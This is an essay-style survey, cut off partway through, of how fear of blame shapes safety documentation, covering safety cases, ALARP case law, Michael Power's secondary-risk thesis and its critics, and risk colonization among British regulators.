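# Secondary risk, blame avoidance and risk colonization in safety documentation

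## Two risks behind every safety document

Safety documentation records what could go wrong with a dangerous activity or product, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and what the people in charge have done about it. Railways, hospitals, oil companies, air forces and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence produce it, often because a regulator requires it. Its writers have to worry both that the hazard may hurt someone and that, if it does, people will use the document to find out who saw it coming. One line of research, rooted in accounting and the study of regulation, holds that the second worry increasingly governs how these documents are written. A related theory, risk colonization, describes how the language of risk has spread through regulators and other institutions until it defines what they govern and how. But there is also evidence that people who expect to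 answer for their records keep better ones.

### Safety cases and hazard logs

A safety case, the most ambitious kind of safety document, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) says the argument should be "clear, comprehensive and defensible" and should conclude only that the system is acceptably safe to use in the setting the document describes. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to convince someone that the remaining risk is tolerable. The setting has to be specified because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong one.

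Under an older style of regulation, operators showed that a plant was safe by complying with the regulator's rules. Safety cases instead required operators to make their own argument that the plant was safe. They grew out of several British disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as is reasonably practicable, which is a legal standard. To support the claim, the writer uses the hazard log, a running record of the identified hazards, their risks and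 what the organization has done about them. The pump's log lists three hazards: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. The writer makes a claim about each hazard and breaks it into smaller claims until every one rests directly on evidence.

The argument therefore covers only the hazards in the log. If nobody had entered infection, the case would contain two claims instead of three and would look just as complete. A long safety case can also be inadequate. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that many ran to hundreds of pages of technical analysis with little explanation of how it related to safety. Kelly warns that an organization with a document titled "Safety Case" does not necessarily have a safety case.

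Before an accident, engineers use the hazard log to see what still needs changing, and managers use it to decide what to pay for and whether to sign off. Regulators and independent assessors read the safety case to judge whether the system may operate. After an accident, investigators read the same documents, and a court and journalists may read them too, all knowing what happened. An engineer writes "risk accepted, no further action" to record a decision, but in court the entry is evidence that the company knew about the risk. The writer can usually anticipate both sets of readers and has to write one text for them.

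### Primary and secondary risk

Primary risk is the chance that a hazard harms people, property or the environment. Secondary risk is the chance that an organization or a person suffers blame, legal loss or damage to their reputation over a primary risk. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, draws the distinction from auditing, where the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong and the secondary risk is that the auditors lose money or reputation over it. Power thinks the balance has been shifting towards secondary risk.

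A hospital consent form guards against both risks. It tells the patient what could go wrong while there is still time to refuse, and it later gives the hospital evidence that the patient knew. Most of the patients interviewed for *The consent process* assumed that the form existed mainly to stop them suing, and one called it the hospital's "get out of jail free card". A few saw both uses, including a woman who wanted to make the decisions about her own body and also thought her signature safeguarded the staff. Staff divide in much the same way. *Written versus verbal consent* reports interviews about recruiting women to a medical trial around childbirth. One doctor valued the signature because it gave a woman a little extra time to be sure, while another wanted it as protection in case a woman became unwell and blamed someone.

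A systematic review, *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, is harsher, stating that written consent generally exists to protect clinicians and hospitals from litigation rather than to benefit patients. These are mostly opinions about purpose, and patients can only guess at a hospital's motives. They do not show that self-protection left anyone worse informed, though the review cites a study that found that consent forms described risks poorly.

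It often makes no difference which risk the writer has in mind. A clear warning about bleeding helps the patient decide and helps the hospital in court, and preventing an accident is the surest way to avoid blame for it. The cases that need explaining are those where protecting people from harm conflicts with protecting the institution from blame. For example, a form that lists forty remote complications in small print may give the hospital a stronger defence but explain the risks less clearly to the patient.

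The two risks are sometimes hard to separate. Power concedes that the distinction could be called artificial for an organization whose assets consist mostly of its reputation, since losing that reputation is then the main hazard of the business. This objection is weaker for safety documents, because the person the hazard injures, such as a patient or a passenger, is usually not the one whose reputation suffers.

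### Liability and "reasonably practicable"

Secondary risk often takes the form of liability, which is legal responsibility for a harm or a breach of duty. Liability may be civil, where the injured person sues for compensation, or criminal, where the state prosecutes. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made it a crime for employers to expose workers to an unreasonable level of risk, even if no one came to harm (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015, *Mobilizing risk*).

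What counts as unreasonable depends on whether the employer has done what is "reasonably practicable", a phrase from mining law that means reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Court of Appeal gave the phrase this meaning in 1949, in Edwards v National Coal Board. A colliery timberman had died when a hidden defect made the side of an underground roadway fall, and his widow sued. Statute required the mine owner to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner was liable unless it could prove that this had not been reasonably practicable.

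The court described a pair of scales on which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused from averting the risk only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025) quotes the sentence of the judgment that matters most for documents, which says that the owner has to do this weighing before the accident.

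The Coal Board lost. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting that roadway was reasonably practicable, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports. Demeritt and colleagues report the opposite result, that the court thought it too expensive to shore up every roadway, but the Board had made no such calculation.

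So the law requires an employer to think about a precaution in advance and to be able to prove it, and a written record is the obvious proof. The record therefore has a defensive use from the start. That use is hard to object to when the record protects only people who have done the thinking, but it may also protect people who only appear to have done it.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not. Unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer may have to adopt a measure whose costs exceed its benefits, and the larger the risk, the larger the permissible excess.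 HSE offers no formula for when the excess becomes gross. In most cases, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognized good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits.

The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older civil cases still guide how the phrase is interpreted under the 1974 Act. However, the Act's general duties do not themselves give an injured worker a right to sue.

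### Foreseeability, and the cost of knowing

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have seen it coming. If it was not foreseeable, a court will not normally find negligence. What an organization actually knew can therefore decide a case, and the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) illustrates the consequences for internal papers.

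Workers in English knitting factories claimed that years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels had damaged their hearing. An official code from 1972 recommended a limit of 90. The court held, by three judges to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. It allowed two years for bringing in protection, so potential liability began on 1 January 1990. Two better-informed firms, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would harm some workers, so their potential liability began earlier, at the start of 1985.

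Part of the proof came from the firms' own files. The UK Supreme Court's judgment describes a Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 with a table showing a 10% risk of hearing damage after forty years at 85 decibels. According to the memorandum, a company wanting zero risk should expose nobody to more than 80 decibels over an eight-hour day. In 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer circulated a note strongly recommending hearing protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. The trial judge admitted that it was "not attractive" for firms with safety departments to fare worse than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but thought it inevitable under a test that depends on what the individual employer understood.

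Legal risk seems to give employers a reason never to write such a memorandum, but it can also prompt them to act on the danger. The same evidence showed that proposed legislation and a rising number of claims had driven Courtaulds to act on noise in the first place. Whether knowledge increases an employer's liability also depends on the legal rule. The two dissenting judges would have held the employers liable from the late 1970s, whether or not they knew of the danger, because all of them should have known.

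Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also questioned how far the test should favour safety. He wrote that requiring "substantial disproportion" was an unjustified gloss on the words of the statute. His remark did not decide the case, and HSE still asks for gross disproportion in its guidance. Bampton, who heads the British Occupational Hygiene Society, said in 2025 that the approach was being reworked.

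### Who gets to see the file

This troubles a writer mainly because a lawsuit could expose the memorandum. During discovery, which English courts now call disclosure, a party must hand over relevant internal documents, including those that damage its own case. The main exception is legal privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and certain documents it prepared for litigation.

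The House of Lords set the limits of the exception in another widow's claim, *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). Two days after a collision killed a train driver, two of the Board's officers prepared an internal report for both safety and legal purposes. The court described the safety purpose as the more immediate, in a passage quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer. The Board could not withhold the report, because litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. According to a summary of the case, the judges were weighing free communication between clients and lawyers against having all the relevant material before the court. Even a report with two purposes of equal weight fails the test, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

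A report written mainly for litigation, by contrast, can be privileged. New Law Journal's *Privilege wrangle* (2008) covers a dispute over a company's report on an explosion at an oil storage terminal. The other side argued that the company had written it chiefly to satisfy the major-accident regulations. The High Court found that those regulations did not explicitly require such a report, so litigation could still have been its dominant purpose.

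A company that wants to withhold its account of an accident from the opposing party in a lawsuit thus has a reason to conduct the inquiry through its lawyers. Safety cases and hazard logs can seldom be protected this way, because engineers write them for safety, long before anyone expects a lawsuit.

### What makes a document defensive

Defensive documentation means records whose writers care more about how the text will look after a failure than about its use in preventing one. It is easy to confuse with other faults, such as error and box-ticking. Suppose the insulin pump's hazard log has no entry for a keypad that sometimes registers a digit twice. The engineers may have made an error, either because they never noticed the problem or because they looked only for evidence that the keypad worked, a habit Hawkins calls confirmation bias. People with nothing to fear make such errors too. Or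 a contractor may have been box-ticking, copying the log from last year's pump because the rules require one, with no thought of courts or patients. An official review made a similar complaint about the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006, calling it a "paperwork" exercise.

If someone saw the keypad fault in testing and reported that the tests found none, that is a lie. Defensive writing doesn't require a false statement. Someone who knows about the fault might leave it out, or file it under "user training", because a plain entry would show that the company knew. Defensive writing can also add warnings and signatures that protect the company and do nothing for the patient.

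One way to tell these apart is to ask what the writer would have written if no blame could follow. The honest mistake and the copied log would stay the same, while the defensive entry would change. But the answer depends on the writer's motive, which a reader can seldom tell from the log, since the keypad is missing whether the cause was ignorance, indifference or fear.

Three questions follow. Is secondary risk really displacing primary risk in what organizations manage, or are complaints of defensiveness just easier to find than proof? How does the habit of treating problems as risks spread from one institution to another, and how much of that spread is due to blame? When people write a safety argument with a future accuser in mind, which claims become vaguer, what do they leave out, and what improves?

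## Power's argument that organizations manage their own risk first

The claim that secondary risk is displacing primary risk comes mainly from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE). Power's CV (2024) lists four years at an audit firm in the 1980s. In June 2004 he presented the argument to chartered accountants in a lecture that their professional institute helped to fund, and the think tank Demos published a longer version the same year. Power offers less evidence as he extends the argument from auditors to organizations of every kind.

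### From the audit to "everything"

Auditors originally divided "audit risk" into risks that came from the client's business and risks that came from the audit itself, such as relying on a misleading sample of transactions. Power argues that they gradually widened the term to include risks to the auditors themselves. Firms became choosier about clients and paid more attention to how they ran their own practices. Power thinks this made sense for each firm, but he worries about the profession as a whole, because society gave auditors a monopoly on this work so that they would handle a risk on everyone else's behalf.

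Part of Power's evidence came from twenty years of two trade magazines, *Accountancy* and *Accountancy Age*, which he looked through before throwing them away. Risk management appeared regularly only from about the mid-1990s, and in the late 1990s he found more and more commentary on risks to accounting partnerships. Power calls these observations "impressionistic" and says he did no formal content analysis. They are decent evidence of what accountants were worrying about, but they don't show that anyone audited less carefully as a result.

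Internal control means the checks an organization runs on itself, such as who may approve a payment. These checks were a private and rather lowly matter until corporate governance codes brought them into public view during the 1990s. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act went further by requiring directors to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on whether they worked. Once outsiders judge an organization by its controls, it needs controls they can inspect, which in practice means a trail of documents.

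Power also notes that governments and organizations tend to treat very different dangers as failures of control. After the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered his patients, attention turned to the systems for registering and monitoring doctors, and with BSE, a cattle disease, it turned to how farms were managed. Power accepts that societies must organize against such dangers, but he thinks formal systems can make it look as though people have more control than they do.

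Because of reputational risk, Power's argument applies to everything an organization does. In 1995 Shell tried to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. Campaigners organized a boycott of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money, even though sea disposal was, by the calculations, the least environmentally harmful option. Power's other case is the accounting firm Andersen, which collapsed after failing to detect the Enron fraud. He takes it to show that a few employees can bring down a whole firm if the market sees their conduct as a sign of the firm's culture.

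Accountants normally ignore errors too small to be "material". That rule does not work for reputation, because a minor fine can do great damage once the press and the courts take an interest. An organization that wants to protect its reputation therefore has to manage every event, however small.

Brent Spar and Andersen both show that losing a reputation can be very expensive. If the calculations about the Brent Spar were right, protecting Shell's name and protecting the sea required different decisions. Andersen, however, would have protected itself best by catching the fraud. Its collapse gave other auditors reason both to write more defensively and to audit better, and Power offers no way to tell which they did more.

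### How documented process drives out opinion

An organization breaks its work into documented steps and makes someone responsible for each, so staff have to worry about being seen not to follow the procedure as well as about the hazard. A missed signature is much easier to spot than a poor judgement, so they have reason to focus on the signature. Power adds that organizations often exaggerate their legal risks and write extra rules to guard against them. It makes little difference to staff whether a rule comes from a statute, a voluntary code or an office manual.

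Each rule may be reasonable, but Power thinks that together they "force opinion formation underground". People keep their real views out of the file, or write them in coded form surrounded by disclaimers. In the insulin pump example, an engineer who distrusts the keypad could run every required test, sign every form and mention the worry only to a colleague, so the file would be complete but omit an important safety concern.

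Defensiveness in this sense is different from caution. A bank can keep impeccable records while taking enormous risks, and those records change who has to answer for any loss.

Power says university teachers write blander references for students than they used to, so employers trust the references less and pay consultants to check applicants instead. He also cites press predictions that new British money-laundering regulations would lead accountants and lawyers to send the National Criminal Intelligence Service a wave of "defensive" reports. Advisers risk little by reporting an innocent client but may be in serious trouble if they fail to report a guilty one. Economists have modelled this as a problem of excessive reporting.

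The teachers praise everybody and write too little for an employer to use, while the accountants report so many people that the police can't do much with the reports. These examples are weak evidence, however, because the claim about references is an academic's impression of his own line of work and the claim about money laundering was a forecast. Both could be checked, for instance by comparing references from different decades or counting how many reports led to an investigation.

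Rowe, a risk-industry executive, applies Power's argument to the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, in a sponsored article called *Is risk management dangerous?*. He says that most people close to the systems thought modest effort would be enough, but that no company could risk a visible failure, and a large budget was the best defence if something did go wrong. Rowe also says that even those who had not taken the problem seriously had no major trouble. He gives no figures, though, and they may have had simpler systems or benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

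### What would count against the argument

Power concedes that it is "completely rational" for each teacher, doctor or accountant to behave defensively. This strengthens his argument in one way, because it doesn't depend on anyone being a coward. It also explains why the habit persists, because a doctor who drops the disclaimers while everyone else keeps them takes on the risk alone. But it makes the motive even harder to infer from the document.

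Power partly answers the objection that the two risks are identical for an organization whose main asset is its reputation. Even in such an organization, he says, individuals face consequences of their own if they are blamed. That is true, but it shifts the argument from organizations to the people in them. An employee who hides a fault to save his job may endanger the firm's reputation as well as its customers.

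Power doubts accountants' frequent claim that liability is to blame for the uninformative wording of audit reports. He predicts that a change in liability law would make only "a small dent", because defensive habits have become part of how organizations work. This is his most testable claim, since studies of such changes can check it directly. If records changed quickly and substantially whenever legislators altered who could be sued, the simpler theory that people respond to lawsuits would be better than his. A small short-term effect would support Power only weakly, since he allows that reform might achieve more over the long term.

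Power also predicted that auditors' reports would settle into a standard, defensive form. Yet he mentions in the same lecture that the US securities regulator expected auditors to qualify, or state reservations in, 20% of their opinions under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. A rate that high would be evidence against his prediction, because investors learn something useful when auditors openly find fault with one company in five.

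The theory can also explain opposite findings, since a thick file could mean that people are covering themselves and a thin one that they have stopped writing down what they think. To test it, a researcher would need separate evidence of what the writers knew, to check whether those with more to fear left more of it out. If they instead recorded faults more fully, Power would be wrong, at least about them. The 2004 lecture contains no such comparison.

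### The Audit Society and its critics

Power had been working towards this argument for a decade. In *The Audit Society* (1997), and in an essay of the same name three years earlier, he argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and elsewhere, and that organizations were reshaping their work to make it auditable. Auditors increasingly examined an organization's system for monitoring itself instead of the work. LSE's summary of the research gives the example of value-for-money audits, which were meant to test whether public policies worked but tended to focus attention on cost and whatever could be measured. Power's later argument about secondary risk adds that people have a motive to keep a good audit trail, because it protects them.

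The harshest reply came from Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*. It deals with the 1994 essay, but several of its objections also apply to the later work. Power had written that the idea of audit mattered more than what different audits involve. Maltby points out that this let Power count anything called an audit as evidence, and offers a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles as a further example. This objection also applies to the later work, because the term "risk management" can be used just as loosely.

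Maltby also objects that Power leaves out the people who would gain from better audits, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Audits also sometimes reveal unwelcome facts. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, in the kind of audit that companies commission and pay for themselves. Maltby chose this single case to make a point, as Power chose his own examples, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that audits mainly produce comfort.

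The most damaging objection concerns method. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable". This means choosing cases because they show the effect, which makes it impossible to say how common the effect is or what causes it. Power had more or less recommended this in a 2003 article that Maltby quotes, where he wrote that the task was to concentrate research on evidence of negative consequences. The examples in the 2004 lecture have the same weakness, because none involves someone who had reason to be defensive and wrote frankly anyway.

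Maltby then questions the motives behind the whole literature, and detects in it "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". On this reading, doctors, academics and civil servants resent having to justify themselves to patients, students and taxpayers, and have found a theory that lets them present their resentment as a social problem.

### A "politics of uncertainty"

Power's proposed remedy, a "politics of uncertainty", makes that accusation easy to understand. People could say openly beforehand that something may fail, and accept afterwards that a failure is not always somebody's fault. Professionals would have "safe havens" where they could give an honest opinion without being blamed if it turned out to be wrong. Organizations would experiment more, question their own control systems and build cultures that do not look for someone to blame. Power admits that his proposal may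 seem idealistic and is underdeveloped.

Power denies that he wants to free professionals from accountability. "Outright rogues" would still face consequences, and he acknowledges that the professions have historically not been accountable enough. He also warns his audience of accountants that changing the liability law would do little for them, and that lobbying too hard for it could damage their reputation.

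The proposal has a gap, however, because somebody has to decide whether a judgement that went wrong was reasonable when the professional made it. If fellow professionals decide, Maltby's suspicion looks justified. If a court or an inquiry decides, professionals will want written records as evidence and will go back to keeping defensive files. British employers already have this problem when they must prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. Power's case for trusting professionals more also depends on their having judged better when they had to document less, but he gives no evidence that they did.

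### Universities and banks

Power, Scheytt and two colleagues (2009) developed the part of the argument about reputation in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, a study of English universities. They argue that concern for reputation now shapes what organizations pay attention to and how they arrange their work. Outside bodies that rank universities create the risk of a poor ranking, which barely existed before. Universities respond by changing particular practices and also become more anxious about their reputations in general.

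University risk registers, the lists in which universities record and rate their risks, partly support Power's argument. In 2000, England's funding council required every university to introduce risk management. *The Risk University* (Huber, 2011) examined a small number of the resulting registers and found that reputational risk was an "all-purpose tool" that could cover almost any problem. But Huber's explanation has little to do with blame. Huber argues that teaching and research are hard to describe as manageable risks, so administrators needed a substitute they could connect to decisions, and reputation was convenient.

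The registers also differed with a university's size, its research focus and how collectively it made decisions. Cambridge complained that the new management methods were "alien to the character of the University", while other universities embraced them. Huber looked only at registers from central administrations in a single year, and describes the work as a first attempt. Even so, the variety suggests that local circumstances matter more than a general theory of defensiveness implies.

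Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, applies his argument to a much bigger case, the financial crisis of 2008. He criticizes enterprise risk management, which tries to bring all of an organization's risks into one system and keep them within a stated "appetite". He argues that the security it provides is limited at best and may be an illusion, because the system doesn't deal with the connections between organizations. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a management blogger's review, quotes his explanation of why people like it anyway. Ticking boxes is hard work, but it is mentally more comfortable than imagining what else could go wrong, and Power describes the ability to audit it all as "a defence against anxiety". On this account, people may fill in a risk register mainly to reassure themselves rather than to avoid blame.

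Power also discusses blame in an essay for Risk&Regulation (2011), an LSE magazine. He argues that financial firms and their staff tried to avoid it by following the accepted principles of risk management. Although this was cautious for each of them, it was reckless overall because their systems became more alike and more likely to miss the same things. The systems focused on the soundness of each firm and gave too little weight to the links between banks.

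In the same essay Power says that enterprise risk management spread largely because accountants, insurers and finance professionals were looking for new services to sell. This is plausible, but it makes fear of blame a smaller part of the explanation, since a company may have a risk register because a consultant sold it one and not because it feared blame.

### Riskwork, and what Power now concedes

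Power also admitted in 2011 that his book *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) had not dealt in detail with what happens inside organizations. He set out to do that in his next project. In *The everyday life of risk management* (2014), he notes that researchers usually study risk management after a disaster, when hindsight may make it look worse than it was. He and his colleagues looked at ordinary practice instead, and found that the same device could have opposite effects. A risk map, for example, could help different groups commit to a project or distract them and encourage mere compliance, depending largely on other factors.

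The resulting book, *Riskwork* (2016), is more careful than the 2004 lecture. In an LSE essay adapted from its postscript, Power notes that the checklists pilots and surgeons use save lives and can also serve as records for an investigator. He wants research to establish under what conditions record-keeping begins to distract people from saving lives. He still thinks many studies show people building audit trails to protect themselves, possibly increasing risk overall. But he urges researchers to go beyond general assertions about blame avoidance, and describes staff as "sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing" to the pressure to make everything auditable.

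In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to critics who had found that his 1997 book concentrated on Britain, tended to select cases that showed the effect, and had no theory of the underlying mechanism. He answers with a 2021 model of how audit trails form and change within organizations. The model can supply the missing mechanism, but solving the selection problem requires cases that researchers chose without knowing whether they would find defensiveness.

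## Risk colonization and the comparisons that test it

One way to avoid Power's selection problem is to compare organizations that face more blame with those that face less. A theory about how the language of risk spreads through regulators has prompted several such comparisons.

In *A theory of risk colonization*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguish societal risks, which threaten members of society or their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the body that regulates those dangers or the legitimacy of its rules and methods. A contaminated batch of meat is a societal risk, and the chance that a newspaper finds out inspectors passed it is an institutional one. Risk colonization is the process by which risk comes to define what regulators govern, how they govern it and why.

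For a regulator, institutional risk is close in meaning to secondary risk, though not everyone uses the term this way. Merkelsen (2018), in *Institutional Risk*, defines institutional risk as the risk that a regulator will miss its objectives. That would include failures nobody notices, but the theory of risk colonization depends on failures being noticed.

### How the loop works

*Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006), a short essay on the theory, starts from the fact that regulators cannot prevent every harm. They have too little money and incomplete knowledge, some firms disobey them, and their rules have side effects. When nobody supervises a regulator closely, its failures may stay hidden for years. In the early 1990s, for example, British officials failed to enforce the controls on BSE in slaughterhouses.

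Closer scrutiny exposes such failures and creates new kinds. A regulator that has to record its mistakes, anticipate future ones and meet targets can visibly fail in many more ways. Rothstein's paradox is that "better regulation" itself creates risk for the regulator.

The regulator can protect itself from blame by describing its job differently. If a government has promised to defend a town against flooding, any flood there breaks the promise. If it has promised only to keep the yearly chance of a flood below an agreed level, it has accepted in advance that some floods may happen, and a single flood is little evidence that it failed. Rothstein's *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* describes roughly this change in England's environment department, which moved from "flood defence" to "flood risk management". Because the new description is useful, officials apply it to more of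 their work, which gives auditors more risk assessments to check and the regulator more ways to fail.

Rothstein expects independent agencies to be especially prone to this. In a traditional ministry, an elected minister could justify a decision, and it could be hard to tell which department was to blame for a failure. Agencies have no elected head, so governments scrutinize them more closely, and they need another way to justify what they do. Rothstein's examples include the US Environmental Protection Agency and Britain's HSE, which both developed risk assessment tools in the 1980s.

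An agency can do all of this in good faith. With a hundred inspectors and ten thousand sites, it has to choose which to visit, and visiting the most dangerous first is sensible. But, as with a hazard log, the documents alone would seldom show whether the agency was using risk to choose well or to excuse itself.

### Beck, Furedi, Luhmann and Power

The best-known rival explanation comes from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that people now live in a "risk society" facing new kinds of danger. The sociologist Frank Furedi thinks the risk society is an illusion and blames a "climate of fear" spread by scaremongers. Both look for the cause in society at large, while Rothstein looks for it in regulation, where officials increasingly have to account for what they failed to prevent.

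If Beck is right, the language of risk should be most common around new dangers, and if Furedi is right, it should follow public alarm. On Rothstein's account, it should follow scrutiny of the regulator, even where the danger is old and the public calm. One of Rothstein's examples is the supervision of offenders on probation, which officials now describe as managing risk. This example counts against Beck, because released prisoners are not a new danger, but not against Furedi, because the public is afraid of them.

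The loop depends on an idea from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that when people frame a decision as a risk, they treat success and failure as probabilities, and so allow for failure before it happens. This explains why the word "risk" is used for both dangers to the public and threats to the regulator. Rothstein later called an acceptable risk a "euphemistic boundary" between an adverse outcome people will accept and a failure they won't.

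Rothstein describes Power as seeing risk management as a fad, which understates Power's argument about secondary risk. The two theories are close, but Power is mostly concerned with how people do their work once they have to document it. Risk colonization explains why officials come to treat problems that few people used to call risks, such as child welfare, as something for risk managers.

### Risk ratings in mental health care

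Rothstein also lists mental health patients among the people whom state agencies have turned into "risk management problems". A few patients kill themselves and a very few attack someone else, and no service can prevent every case. After a death, an inquest or inquiry asks whether staff should have foreseen it. Staff can answer by pointing to a form that rates each patient as low, medium or high risk. If the patient was rated "low risk", they can say the death was one of the few that such a rating allows for. But staff can now also be faulted for leaving the form blank, which an investigator can easily see. The service may respond by requiring the form at every admission and discharge, so that nurses and patients spend more of their conversation on risk.

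The ratings are poor at predicting suicide. *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies. Over about five years, 5.5% of the patients in high-risk groups died by suicide, against 1% of the others. If a service put 200 of its 1,000 patients in the high-risk group, these rates would mean 11 suicides among the 200 and 8 among the other 800. The rating carries information, but very few of the patients rated high risk would die by suicide, and staff who relied on it would miss many of the deaths. Predictions in newer studies were no more accurate than in older ones.

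Forms that predict violence do somewhat better. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) found in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* that 41% of people rated as moderate or high risk later committed violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most people in such studies never become violent.

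NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, tells staff in its 2022 self-harm guideline not to use risk tools or low, medium and high ratings to predict suicide or further self-harm, and not to use the tools to decide who gets treatment. Staff should instead ask what the patient needs and how to keep them safe. For violence on psychiatric wards, however, NICE's 2015 guideline suggests that staff consider using a short checklist rather than relying on judgement alone. These checklists cover the next day or so, when staff can still act on the result.

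In 2011, NICE advised against using risk assessment tools to predict suicide. Yet *Suicide risk assessment in UK mental health services* (Graney, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) examined one tool from each of 85 NHS organizations and found that 84 were meant to predict self-harm or suicide. In 80 of the organizations, staff used the scores to decide on care.

Fear of blame better explains why a service would want the forms than why it would keep them against official advice. Ignoring national guidance exposes a hospital to criticism, so managers concerned only with avoiding blame should have dropped the forms after 2011. They may not have known about the guidance, or they may have thought they would be criticized more harshly at an inquest for a missing form than for a useless one. Some clinicians also told Graney and colleagues that the tools helped them communicate.

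### Whether regulators solve problems or shift blame

Five years before the theory appeared, Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, examined how British regulators react when people demand more openness from them. They studied six areas of regulation: radon gas in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene in the air, pesticide residues, and sex offenders released after crimes against children. Only the last three had come under growing pressure. This fits poorly with any claim that society as a whole has become more demanding about risk, and Hood and Rothstein make that point about Beck.

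In the three areas under pressure, they tested whether organizations complied, carried on as before while appearing to comply, or retreated in stages. They found some of each. Organizations' efforts to limit blame and liability best explained the mixture, because the best way for an organization to limit them depended on its position.

The Sex Offenders Act 1997 required the police to keep a register of offenders, which made it easier to blame officials if someone on the register offended again. Police, probation and social services began to share information and use written checklists. Many of the officials interviewed said the checklists would give them a defence, since they could show they had followed the procedure. Police and probation officers also leaned towards cautious ratings to protect themselves, so they classed many people as high risk. Local authorities then had to find housing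 for these people, and a few refused. Classing so many people as high risk also made the label less useful for deciding whom to watch.

But when the agencies shared responsibility, they also shared what each of them knew. Hood and Rothstein conclude that the police improved the information available to everyone, even if their main aim was to spread the blame. Hood and Rothstein don't show whether fewer children came to harm.

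The clearest move towards openness came in drinking water. In 1980 the European Community set a limit for pesticides of 0.1 parts per billion, meant to be practically zero. British officials at first assumed that suppliers met it and saw little need to check. When research showed many breaches, the government replied that most were harmless, and ministers told suppliers that they could exceed the limit if they met looser limits based on health. In 1989 the government privatized the water suppliers in England and Wales, and new rules required them to monitor residues and publish the results. The suppliers spent about £2 billion on meeting the limit and passed the cost on to their customers.

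Hood and Rothstein argue that the government no longer had a reason to hide the breaches once somebody else was responsible for them. So blame avoidance first kept the figures secret and later helped make them public. It is less clear that the public became safer, since the government may have been right that most breaches were harmless.

The study has an advantage over Power's examples because it includes areas where little was happening. But Hood and Rothstein judged openness without measuring it, and they inferred most motives from what organizations did and what officials said in interviews.

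In *The risk organisation*, Huber and Rothstein (2013) later studied what happened after England's universities and Defra, the environment department, adopted risk management. Advocates had promised that it would challenge old habits and make nervous organizations more willing to accept some failure. Instead, staff reinterpreted it to fit their existing beliefs and practices. Huber and Rothstein tentatively call the result a "risk organization", one that looks for its possible failures and also reconciles itself to them. A safety document can serve both purposes, since the same entry may identify a hazard and explain why nobody will do more about it.

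### Workplace safety and food safety

Demeritt and colleagues make the most useful comparison within one country, between Britain's regulation of workplace safety and its regulation of food. They used policy documents, earlier research and some twenty interviews with regulators. Both areas share a legal system and a political culture, and many local inspectors work in both. Governments also pressed both to become "risk-based", which means concentrating on the most likely and most serious dangers.

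Yet workplace safety and food safety regulation in Britain have sharply different goals. An employer has to do only what is reasonably practicable, but this limit does not apply to a food business. Since 1872 the law has forbidden the sale of food that is "injurious to health", and a seller of unsafe food must prove that somebody else was at fault or that it made all reasonable checks, whatever they cost. Parliament kept this duty even after the BSE crisis, when the government replaced the old system with the Food Standards Agency (FSA).

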